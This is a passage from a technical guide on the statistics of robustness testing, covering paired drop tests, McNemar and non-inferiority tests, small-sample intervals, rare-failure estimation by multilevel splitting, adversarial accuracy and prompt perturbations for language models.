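| Perturbed accuracy | 89% | 1.0 | 87.1% to 90.9% |
| Drop, ignoring the pairing | 2 points | 1.3 | −0.6 to 4.6 points |
| Drop, paired | 2 points | 1.0 | 0.04 to 3.96 points |

The intervals for the two accuracies overlap, but the paired interval for the drop excludes zero, so checking for overlap is a poor way to decide whether a drop is real.

Pairing helps because a photograph that is hard without the perturbation tends to be hard with it too, and this shared difficulty cancels out. The benefit is greatest when accuracy is near 50% and few answers change. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model with about 50% accuracy, where compression changes the correctness of 10% of the answers. Ignoring the pairing there would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large.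 *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that a paired comparison can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired one can.

### McNemar's test

If a perturbation does no harm on balance, an answer whose correctness changes is equally likely to change in either direction. The tester can then ask how often 100 tosses of a fair coin would split as unevenly as 60 to 40. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses the statistic

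(losses − gains)² / (losses + gains) = (60 − 40)² / 100 = 4.0.

Comparing this statistic with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives a *p*-value of about 0.046, which approximates the probability of a split at least this uneven if there is no true drop. The exact coin-toss probability is 0.057. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test, which counts only splits with at least 60 losses and gives 0.028.

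At the usual limit of 0.05, whether the result counts as significant depends on the version of the test, so a tester should choose the version before seeing the results. A one-sided test is reasonable when only a loss of accuracy matters, but all three versions are based on the same modest evidence.

The 900 pairs whose correctness did not change have no effect on the statistic. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing test items that are unlikely to change. They ran one language model ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, and found 5,604 that it got right every time or wrong every time. Repeated testing takes much less computation without these questions, but accuracy on the rest can't be used as the model's accuracy on the full set.

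### "No significant drop"

Suppose a tester uses only 100 pairs and finds 6 losses and 4 gains. The drop is again 2 points, but McNemar's statistic is 0.4 and the *p*-value is about 0.53. The tester could truthfully report no significant drop, although the 95% interval for the drop runs from −4.2 to 8.2 points. With a small enough test, almost any network will show no significant drop. With a very large test, a drop of 0.3 points can be significant even if it is too small to matter.

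Miller's illustration comes close to this mistake. It compares two fictional language models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test but trails by 3.1 on a coding test and by 2.7 on a multilingual one. Only the mathematics difference is significant, and Miller suggests that a careful analyst would tend to conclude that Galleon, not Dreadnought, is better overall. But the confidence intervals run from −7.2 to +1.0 for coding and from −6.1 to +0.7 for the multilingual test, so Galleon could be well behind on both.

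Under the 2025 ISO/IEC draft, by contrast, a system passes if its measured drop is below a preset threshold. The draft requires no minimum sample size and no confidence bound on the drop. With a permitted drop of 3 points, the network in the 1,000-pair example passes. However, a network with a true drop of 4 points would also pass about 15% of the time on 1,000 pairs, if 10% of its answers switched between right and wrong. On 100 pairs it would pass about 32% of the time, so a supplier with a poor network would have a better chance of passing with a smaller test.

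### Non-inferiority testing

Non-inferiority testing puts the burden of proof on the claim of robustness. The tester starts from the assumption that the true drop is at least as large as the permitted drop *M*, and rejects it only if the data contradict it. In practice, the network passes if

measured drop + 1.645 · SE < *M*.

The left-hand side is a one-sided 95% upper bound on the drop. In the example it is 2 + 1.645 × 1.0, or about 3.6 points. This exceeds the permitted 3, so the test has not shown that the network is robust enough. It has not shown that the network is too fragile either, since the true drop may well be below 3.

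A steadier network that lost 20 right answers and gained none would also drop by 2 points, but its standard error would be only 0.44. Its upper bound would be about 2.7 points, so it would pass. Establishing the same drop takes more test data when a network frequently changes its answers.

The tester can estimate the number of pairs in advance. If *v* is *L* + *G* − (*L* − *G*)² and *d* is the true drop, an 80% chance of passing requires about

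*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² · *v* / (*M* − *d*)².

Miller gives a similar formula for detecting a difference *δ* with a two-sided test at the 5% level: *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · *v* / *δ*². If *v* is 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. The next table uses *v* = 0.1, which is close to the value in the 1,000-pair example.

| Aim, with an 80% chance of success | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
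| Detect a true drop of 3 points | 870 |
| Detect a true drop of 1 point | 7,800 |
| Show that the drop is below 3 points when it is really 0 | 690 |
| Show that the drop is below 3 points when it is really 2 | 6,200 |

The example failed because its 1,000 pairs were too few to distinguish a drop of 2 points from a drop of 3, as the last row shows.

A related method, equivalence testing, sets limits on change in both directions. Kaplan (2026) uses it in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* to check whether further training has altered a model's behaviour. Kaplan fixes the limits in advance and, where the test detects no change, states how large a change it could have missed. Fixing the limit in advance matters just as much for a permitted drop, because a tester who has already seen an upper bound of 3.6 points could then set the limit at 4.

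### Small test sets

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise the standard intervals that Miller recommends. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. With few results, the approximation can fail badly. If a network finds all 50 cracks in a test set, its standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though the network could still miss cracks in other photographs.

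The Wilson interval avoids this. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

[ *a* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* · √( *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 50 cracks out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. For 45 out of 50, it runs from 78.6% to 95.7%, while the standard interval runs from 81.7% to 98.3%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller tests. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The Bayesian method starts by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the test results. The main simulation favours this method because it draws the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumes. When they tried other distributions, Bayesian intervals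 still generally did no worse than standard ones.

They accept the standard formulas for tests with thousands of questions, so their disagreement with Miller is about small samples. Robustness tests often produce small samples even when the full set is large. The concrete inspector's 1,000 photographs include only 50 cracks, so a tester measuring how many cracks it finds under each kind of haze has only those 50.

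### The bootstrap for RMSE and AUC

RMSE and AUC are not simple averages of right and wrong answers, so the formulas above do not apply to them. The bootstrap estimates their uncertainty by resampling the test set:

1. Draw *n* original inputs at random from the *n* in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep the clean and perturbed results of each input together, calculate the measure for both conditions, and take the difference.
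3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range of the middle 95% of the differences.

For AUC, the tester can draw the positives and negatives separately, which keeps their numbers fixed.

The resamples can contain only errors that are already in the test set. In the regression example, disturbance B left four predictions exact and made the fifth wrong by 11.18. About a third of the resamples leave out this large error and have an RMSE of zero, and the 95% interval for the RMSE runs from 0 to 8.7. Disturbance A made every prediction wrong by 5, so every resample has an RMSE of 5 and the interval has zero width. In the AUC example with three positives and four negatives, about half of the resamples have a perfect AUC, and the interval runs from 0.67 to 1. Five or seven inputs are far too few, but larger test sets have the same problem when a handful of errors dominate the result.

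Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow for accuracy in small tests, and for F1. For measures based on a confusion matrix, they instead simulate plausible values of the matrix's four underlying proportions and recalculate the measure for each set. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages but allows it for more complicated measures.

### Copies of the same input

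ImageNet-C contains 75 altered versions of each photograph, so 1,000 photographs give 75,000 results. Those results are not independent, because the network may misclassify most versions of a photograph of an unusual dog, and every version's drop is measured from the same result on the original photograph.

Survey statisticians describe this loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

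where *m* is the number of copies of each original and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same original. If *ρ* is 0.5 (an invented figure), the design effect for 75 copies is 38. The 75,000 results are then worth about 2,000 independent ones, and a standard error that treats them all as independent is about six times too small.

The remedy is to resample whole photographs, each with all its copies. For a drop in accuracy, the tester can more simply subtract each photograph's average result over its 75 copies from its clean result, which leaves one number per photograph, and calculate the standard error from those 1,000 numbers. The resulting interval applies to new photographs under the same 15 corruptions. It does not cover other corruptions, because the benchmark's designers did not draw the 15 at random from a larger collection.

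On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when allowing for shared passages and 0.44 when ignoring them. On another reading test, RACE-H, the two standard errors differed by only 10%. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each of 30 questions and resampled the questions rather than the paraphrases, because the 180 paraphrases were not independent tests.

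Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how shared templates affect the spread of scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as the numbers. A language model's score on 100-problem tests had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

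Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85%, which is still too low, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary. When Qiu tested models on programming tasks from a single code repository, there was only one repository to resample, and the intervals never contained the score for the full set. Estimating *ρ* from earlier results on other templates or from other models, and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly, brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. Medical tests have the same problem. Testing the prostate cancer detector on three external sources can reveal a problem, but three are too few to show how much its performance varies between hospitals.

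### Testing many perturbations

A tester who checks 75 combinations of corruption and severity at the 5% level should expect three or four false alarms even if none of the combinations is harmful. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 98%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/75, or about 0.0007. It remains valid when the tests use the same photographs, though it then tends to be stricter than necessary.

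Selecting the largest drop creates the same problem. *VLM-RobustBench* reports the worst of 133 settings, and one of its tests has 532 questions. Suppose that 20% of answers on that test switched between right and wrong in every setting, with no true drop in accuracy. Each measured drop would have a standard error of 1.9 points, and the largest would typically be around 3 to 5 points by chance. Retesting the worst setting on new questions would give a fairer estimate.

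When a network has to pass a non-inferiority test for every perturbation, no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary. A network that is too fragile under one perturbation has at most about a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most about a 5% chance of passing them all. But requiring a pass on every test also makes good networks more likely to fail. A network with an 80% chance of passing each of 15 independent tests has only a 3.5% chance of passing all 15, so each test needs much more data.

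Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine McNemar tests from several benchmarks. The pooled test adds up the losses and gains, which works well when the damage is spread across benchmarks. The max-drop test compares the largest standardised drop with the largest that chance produces in simulations, which suits damage to a single benchmark. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the *p*-values, so that three *p*-values of 0.10, for example, combine to 0.03.

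They flag a model if any of the three *p*-values is below 0.05, and they report that this can detect a drop as small as 0.3 points. Their example is a 70-billion-parameter model tested on about 20,000 questions, with *p*-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. This is weak evidence, because a false positive becomes more likely with three tests per model and 13 compressed models. A Bonferroni correction for the three tests alone would lower the threshold to 0.017, and the drop would no longer be significant. The larger drops, such as one of 0.79 points with a pooled *p*-value of 0.00002, are much more convincing.

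All three methods assume that each benchmark has its own independent questions. They would overstate the evidence from 15 perturbations of the same photographs, where three *p*-values of 0.10 may all reflect the same few difficult images. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired formula to more than two models with repeated-measures analysis of variance, which accounts for shared questions. The same approach could compare one network's results under several perturbations.

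### No failures, and the largest error

Suppose a network passes all *n* independent tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a network passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Passing 300 tests therefore puts the bound at about 1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. Versions of the same input do not count as separate tests, so if 100 photographs pass in all 75 versions, the bound may be closer to 3/100 than to 3/7,500. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent tests without a failure.

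A similar calculation applies to the maximum error in regression. Assuming no exact ties, each error has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile, so the chance that all *n* independent errors do is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 tests and 4.8% for 59. With 59 tests, the largest observed error therefore has a 95% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, whatever the distribution of the errors. The same chance of exceeding the 99th percentile requires 299 tests.

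Up to 5% of future errors may still exceed the largest error in the first 59 tests, by any amount. If the tester runs another 59 tests under the same conditions, there is an even chance that the new set contains a larger error, because the largest of all 118 is equally likely to be in either set. A sensor fault that affects one input in 1,000 and ruins the forecast has a 94% chance of not appearing in 59 tests.

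### What evaluators do in practice

Most of the evidence on statistical practice comes from tests of language models. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate because agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was only moderate. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a review of medical benchmarks, found that 30% reported a mean and standard deviation over several runs but did not test the differences between models. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, cites a 2020 finding that many standard language test sets are too small to detect the improvements that papers claim.

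Even published confidence intervals can be misleading. The technical report on the Llama 3 language models includes them, but Miller argues that they are probably too narrow for reading tests, where many questions share a passage, and too wide for some tests that give partial credit. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends reporting intervals for paired differences rather than relying on *p*-values alone, and uses simulations to choose its default methods.

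More data reduces only some kinds of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied tests in which one language model grades another's answers. The grades depend on which model does the grading and how the instructions are worded. In two applications, standard errors that ignored this variation were 53–70% too small. Grading more answers with the same model and instructions narrowed the confidence intervals without removing the error, so intervals from larger tests contained the true value less often.

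## What can tests on samples say about rare and worst-case failures?

If *n* independent tests produce no failures, they show only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so plain random testing becomes impractical for rates far below one in a million. Estimating such small rates requires special sampling methods. Random testing also reveals little about failures that someone might look for on purpose, and finding the most harmful perturbation requires a search.

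### Three quantities on one scale

Take a test input *x* with true class *y*, and let *δ* be a random perturbation within a stated limit, such as a change of at most 0.01 in each pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The network's failure probability at *x* is

*p*(*x*) = P( *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y* ).

Researchers call 1 − *p*(*x*) probabilistic robustness. Suppose a tester has 100 photographs. For 90 of them, no perturbation within the limit causes a failure. For another nine, one random perturbation in a million causes a failure, and for the last photograph, half of random perturbations do.

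| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy under random perturbation | 99.5% |
| Share of photographs with a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| Share of photographs with no failure anywhere within the limit | 90% |

The last row is worst-case accuracy, which counts a photograph that fails once in a million times the same as one that fails half the time. The nine rare cases barely affect the average. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places probabilistic robustness between the average and the worst case, because it allows a small proportion of harmful perturbations. Probabilistic robustness is suited to disturbances that arise by chance, and worst-case accuracy to perturbations chosen by an attacker.

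*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) defines probabilistic robustness over pairs of inputs instead of around one input. For two random inputs at most *δ* apart, the outputs must differ by no more than *k* times the distance between the inputs, with probability at least 1 − *ε*. This definition covers the whole domain of use, but it requires a model of which inputs occur there. Like stability, this property doesn't depend on whether the outputs are correct.

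### Why a search finds what noise misses

Suppose a network sorts images into two classes and, near one photograph of 100 × 100 pixels, its score for the right class exceeds its score for the wrong class by 5 plus the sum of all 10,000 pixel changes. The network fails if this margin drops below zero.

If the pixel changes are independent and uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, they mostly cancel out. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 · √(10,000/3), or about 0.58, so a failure requires a sum almost nine standard deviations from the mean, which has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. A tester who tried a billion noisy copies a second would typically wait more than ten years for one failure.

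A search can find a failure in one step. The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to lower the margin, and darkening every pixel by slightly more than 0.0005, a twentieth of the permitted change, makes the network fail.

Real networks show the same gap. In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) tested three networks on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. PGD (projected gradient descent) is a search that repeatedly follows the gradient. The last two rows show two versions of adversarial training, which here means training on images altered by such a search.

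| Training | Clean accuracy | With random noise | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 93.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 87.25% | 87.24% | 47.19% |
| Adversarial, Madry's method | 87.14% | 87.08% | 47.32% |

The ordinary network is the most accurate of the three under noise and the least accurate under attack.

The failure probability also depends heavily on the noise model. If a lighting change shifts all 10,000 pixels in the example by the same random amount between −0.01 and 0.01, the network fails whenever the shift is below −0.0005. The probability is then 47.5% instead of 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, even though the limit on each pixel is the same. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for when the distribution of perturbations is unknown.

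### Multilevel splitting

With *n* random perturbations, the relative standard error of an estimated failure probability *p* is about 1/√(*np*). Reducing this error to 10% therefore takes about 100/*p* samples. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule, stating that estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² samples.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number of samples needed by using multilevel splitting, a method from 1951. The method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Let *s* be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, so that the network fails when *s* ≥ 0.

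1. Draw *N* random perturbations and calculate *s* for each.
2. Set a level that a tenth of them reach.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are *N* again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes *s* below the level. The rule for accepting steps keeps the copies distributed like random noise that happens to reach the level.
5. Set a higher level in the same way and repeat, until the level reaches zero.

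The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions of samples kept in each round and the fraction of the final set that causes a failure. If six rounds each keep a tenth of the samples, and 30% of the final set cause a failure, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 × 10⁻⁷.

The moves require many runs of the network in each round. With 10,000 copies and 1,000 steps each, a setting that Webb and colleagues used, one round takes ten million runs. The example would take about 60 million, compared with 330 million for plain sampling at a 10% error. The advantage is far greater for rarer failures. At a failure probability *p* of 10⁻¹⁵, splitting takes about 140 million runs and plain sampling takes 10¹⁷. According to *SCARCE* (2026), the number of runs grows with log(1/*p*) for splitting and with 1/*p* for plain sampling.

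If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a preset minimum and report a probability of zero. A reported zero can mean that there are no failures or that they are rarer than the minimum.

The first test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. It came with 500 required properties, and formal methods had already shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 and of none of the other 328. Plain sampling missed eight of the 172 even with ten billion samples. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting.

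On image classifiers, including one with about two million weights, the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. Estimates for rarer failures could not be checked this way. The copies may all gather around one kind of failure and miss another. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that this can make the estimate inaccurate, and they propose choosing the levels so that copies survive in several directions.

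Failure probabilities can also show changes in robustness that a yes-or-no test would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier while training it to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The training also made failures rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3, failures became more common again after about 20 passes through the training data.

### Testing against a critical probability

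Often a tester needs to know only whether the failure probability is below some limit *p_c*. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) turn this into a hypothesis test in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*. At each step, their method discards only the perturbation with the lowest *s* and replaces it with a copy of another, which it then moves at random. The test stops if every perturbation in the set causes a failure. If that has not happened after *m* replacements, the network passes.

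Under ideal sampling, each replacement lowers the logarithm of the remaining probability by a random amount with mean 1/*N*. Tit and colleagues can therefore calculate the number of replacements, *m*, for which a network with a failure probability of *p_c* or more has at most a chance *α* of passing. For *p_c* = 10⁻³⁰, *α* = 0.01 and two perturbations in the set, *m* is 167. Each replacement takes a few dozen runs of the network, so the test takes several thousand. Plain sampling would need about 5 × 10³⁰ tests without a failure for the same guarantee.

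When the test uses only two perturbations to save computation, it is much better at deciding whether a network passes than at estimating the probability of failure. Each replacement halves the estimate. If the true probability is 10⁻³⁰, a typical run would end after about 138 replacements with an estimate near 10⁻⁴², although the network would still correctly not pass. Using more perturbations makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

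Tit and colleagues compared their test with formal verification on 225 cases from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier had proved safe. It also passed nine that the verifier had rejected, which Tit and colleagues attributed to the critical probability still being too high. Failures can exist even when their probability is below 10⁻⁵⁰.

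The next table compares the two approaches on handwritten digits. The verifier here can fail to prove that an image is safe even when it is.

| Largest change per pixel | Proved to have no failure | Passed the test at 10⁻³⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The true share of images with no failure lies between the two columns, because the test rejects an image only after finding a failure. At the largest limit, that share could be anywhere from 22% to 85%.

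The test also works on larger networks. Of 100 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, 81% passed at *p_c* = 10⁻¹⁵ with changes of up to 0.02, and the test took about 1,540 network runs per photograph. With changes of up to 0.06, 59% passed. These probabilities apply to independent uniform noise in each pixel. No camera's noise matches that model closely enough for 10⁻¹⁵ to be a realistic failure rate in use.

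Both methods treat the network as a black box. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) proposes a more efficient estimator that also uses the network's gradients.

### Training for a low failure probability

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks need special training to make random failures rare. It compares 13 training methods using 229 networks and seven image data sets. Adversarial training usually improved both probabilistic and adversarial robustness more than methods designed for random perturbations did, but those methods kept clean accuracy higher, and their results carried over better from training data to test data. A public leaderboard compares methods on all of these measures.

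Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, train networks by raising a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. They write the bound in terms of the distance between two probability distributions, but it simplifies to

1 − *p*(*x*) ≥ 1 − (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss at any failure).

The loss is −ln of the probability that the network gives the right class. At a failure this probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. An average loss of 0.05 guarantees a failure probability below about 7%. Guaranteeing one in a million would take an average loss below 0.0000007, so the bound is of little use for certifying rare failures. The bound may still be a good training target, and the paper reports consistent improvements. But the paper's claim that the method is theoretically guaranteed to improve robustness is too strong, because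 a lower bound on robustness can rise while robustness itself falls.

### Adversarial accuracy

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after a search for a harmful perturbation within a fixed limit. The simplest search, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*J*).

Here *J* is the network's loss, ∇*J* is its gradient with respect to the input, and *ε* is the largest permitted change per pixel. PGD takes many smaller steps and brings the input back within the limit whenever it goes outside. Other searches use only the network's outputs.

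Every error that a search finds is real, but an unsuccessful search may have missed an error because it stopped too early or started in the wrong place. Adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a better search can only lower this bound. When a tester runs several searches, an input should count as correct only if all of them fail to find an error.

Averaging over searches loses this property. *RDI* (Song, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reports an average adversarial accuracy of 21.8% over four searches for AlexNet on handwritten digits. One of the searches, Square Attack, succeeded on 81.2% of its inputs, so worst-case accuracy on those inputs is at most 18.8%. PGD uses more information about the network but succeeded on only 79.8% within the same limit, so the PGD runs had not found every error.

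The best published networks do much better under attack than the ones Pu and colleagues tested. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported a then-record adversarial accuracy of about 74% on CIFAR-10, with the same limit of 8/255 and a stronger combination of searches. They also found that human accuracy on such images levels off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer show the original object.

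### The smallest harmful perturbation

A tester can also ask how large a perturbation must be to cause a failure, rather than fixing a limit and counting failures. If the margin in favour of the right class is *g*, and no perturbation of size 1 can lower it by more than *L*, then every harmful perturbation has size at least *g*/*L*. In the 10,000-pixel example, *g* is 5 and *L* is 10,000, which gives 0.0005 per pixel, the same change that the search found.

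For a real network, the slope varies from point to point, and *L* has to be the steepest slope anywhere nearby. CLEVER, a score that Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates *L* by calculating the slope at batches of random points around the input and keeping the steepest from each batch. It then fits these maxima with a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, and takes the upper end of that distribution as its estimate of *L*.

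Goodfellow objected the same year that an estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound. He focused on gradient masking, where a network's gradients are a poor guide to how its output responds to larger input changes. For example, if a network first rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, its slope is zero at almost every point. CLEVER would then estimate that no perturbation of any size is harmful, although a small change could push many pixels over a rounding boundary and alter the answer. Webb and colleagues, citing Goodfellow, note that CLEVER's supposed lower bound is often larger than a harmful perturbation already found.

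*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a follow-up paper by Weng and colleagues, handles such rounding steps by replacing the steps' gradient with that of a smooth approximation. This helps when the tester knows which step hides the gradient, but it does not answer Goodfellow's more general point, because random samples can still miss a small region where the slope is steep.

### Indicators that need no search

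Other methods are meant to assess robustness quickly from the network's confidence or internal values. In the 2025 draft, ISO/IEC includes the Shannon entropy of a network's class probabilities and suggests that low entropy (high confidence) across predictions indicates robustness.

But a network can be confidently wrong, because its confidence depends only on the gap between its class scores. In the 10,000-pixel example, the clean margin of 5 gives the right class a probability of 99.3%. Darkening every pixel by 0.01 changes the margin to −95, and the network gives the wrong class a probability of almost exactly 1. Judged by entropy, which has fallen, the network looks more robust when it is wrong. Entropy also depends on the scale of the scores, as hinge loss does.

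Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through a network many times, switching off random units each time. The draft treats the network as robust if the predictions vary little. This variation measures how much the prediction for one input depends on which units are switched off, not how the full network responds to a perturbation. The predictions can also match but be wrong if every run relies on the same misleading cue. The method multiplies the computation for each prediction by the number of runs.

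Curvature methods, such as one by Sekmen and Bilgin that the draft cites, assume that data lie on a surface within the space of all possible inputs. A robust network should turn this surface into a simple one with little curvature. But a simple surface can still be steep. The example network only adds up pixel changes, so it introduces no curvature, yet a change of 0.0005 per pixel defeats it.

Pu and colleagues propose NCCR, which measures how much the outputs of a network's units change when a tester adds slight random noise to an input. It was clearly higher for the ordinary network than for the two with adversarial training, on both CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. So it detected a weakness that accuracy under noise had missed on CIFAR-10. But three networks per data set are little evidence, especially when two of them had similar training. Its scale is also partly arbitrary. In many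 networks, doubling the values in one layer and halving the weights applied to them doubles that layer's contribution to NCCR without changing any of the network's answers.

RDI, from Song and colleagues, measures how well a network separates classes in its internal representation. InterD is the average distance from the centre of each class to the centre of all the classes, and IntraD is the average distance of inputs from the centre of their own class:

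RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD).

RDI ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values are meant to indicate greater robustness. It ranked the six or seven image classifiers tested on each data set in the same order as their average adversarial accuracy. Computing RDI took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 for PGD. Almost all adversarially trained networks had a higher RDI than their ordinary counterparts.

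These results make RDI a promising way to choose which networks to test first. But RDI groups inputs by predicted class, so a network that forms tight, well-separated groups of wrong answers can score highly. Distances inside the network also don't show how much the pixels must change to alter the prediction. On handwritten digits, ResNet-50 had an RDI of 0.66 out of a maximum of 1, but its average adversarial accuracy was 26.6%.

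A score that has no meaning by itself can still give a useful ranking, so it makes sense to use such scores only for comparisons. The ISO/IEC draft recommends this restriction for curvature and for methods that estimate the smallest harmful perturbation from extreme values. It doesn't restrict entropy or dropout in this way, although both have the same weakness. Instead, it lists them with splitting and the test by Tit and colleagues, under a rule that compares the probability of a violation with a critical probability. Testers can't apply that rule to entropy or the variance from dropout because neither is a probability of violation.

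## How are these measures applied to language models and agents?

A language model writes text, and an agent is a language model that also takes actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. The measures for classifiers still apply once someone has marked each answer or finished task as right or wrong. But the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so some answers would change even without any perturbation.

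### Changing the prompt, not the question

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists typing errors, paraphrases and reordered answer options among the variations a model should withstand. When testing an agent, the tester can also change how its tools respond. For example, a flight database might give a departure time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or return an error.

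The perturbation must not change the right answer. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had a language model check samples of their altered questions, and three experts also checked the riskiest kinds of alteration, such as deleted words. The question kept all the information needed to answer it in 99.8% of the judged cases.

The tester also has to recognise equivalent answers. "$5" and "five dollars" mean the same thing, but a program that compares characters would count a flip. If the tester reorders the options in a multiple-choice question so that "B" labels a different option, a model that answers "B" both times has changed its answer. Testers often ask for a single letter or a short final answer to make the comparison easier. With an agent, they can ignore the text and check the result, such as whether the booking changed as requested.

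### How many answers change anyway?

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute to causes such as rounding in the hardware and the load on the server. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) suggests running the same inputs several times to estimate this noise, separately from any test of reworded inputs.

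Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions twice with the original prompts and once with paraphrases. If 8% of the answers change between the two original runs and 11% change between the first original run and the paraphrased run, the tester can attribute only the extra 3 percentage points to the rewording.

The excess needs its own interval. If 50 questions changed in both comparisons, 30 only in the repeat and 60 only in the paraphrase, the formula for a paired drop gives a standard error of √((0.06 + 0.03 − 0.03²)/1,000), or 0.94 points, and a 95% interval from 1.1 to 4.9 points. With 200 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from −1.1 to 7.1 points, and the whole excess could be due to chance.

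The excess is not the share of questions that the paraphrase affects. Take one question, and let *p* be the chance of a right answer with the original prompt and *q* the chance with the paraphrase. Two original runs differ in correctness with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and an original and a paraphrased run with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The excess is

(*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

The excess is zero if *p* is one half, whatever the paraphrase does, and negative if *p* is above one half and the paraphrase makes a right answer more likely. A better design also runs the paraphrase twice and subtracts the average of the two prompts' own disagreement rates, which leaves (*p* − *q*)². For *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.7, two original runs differ 18% of the time, two paraphrased runs 42%, and one of each 34%. The excess is 16 points over the original's rate and 4 points over the average.

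A drop in accuracy needs no such correction, because random changes are as likely to raise accuracy as to lower it, so they only widen the interval.

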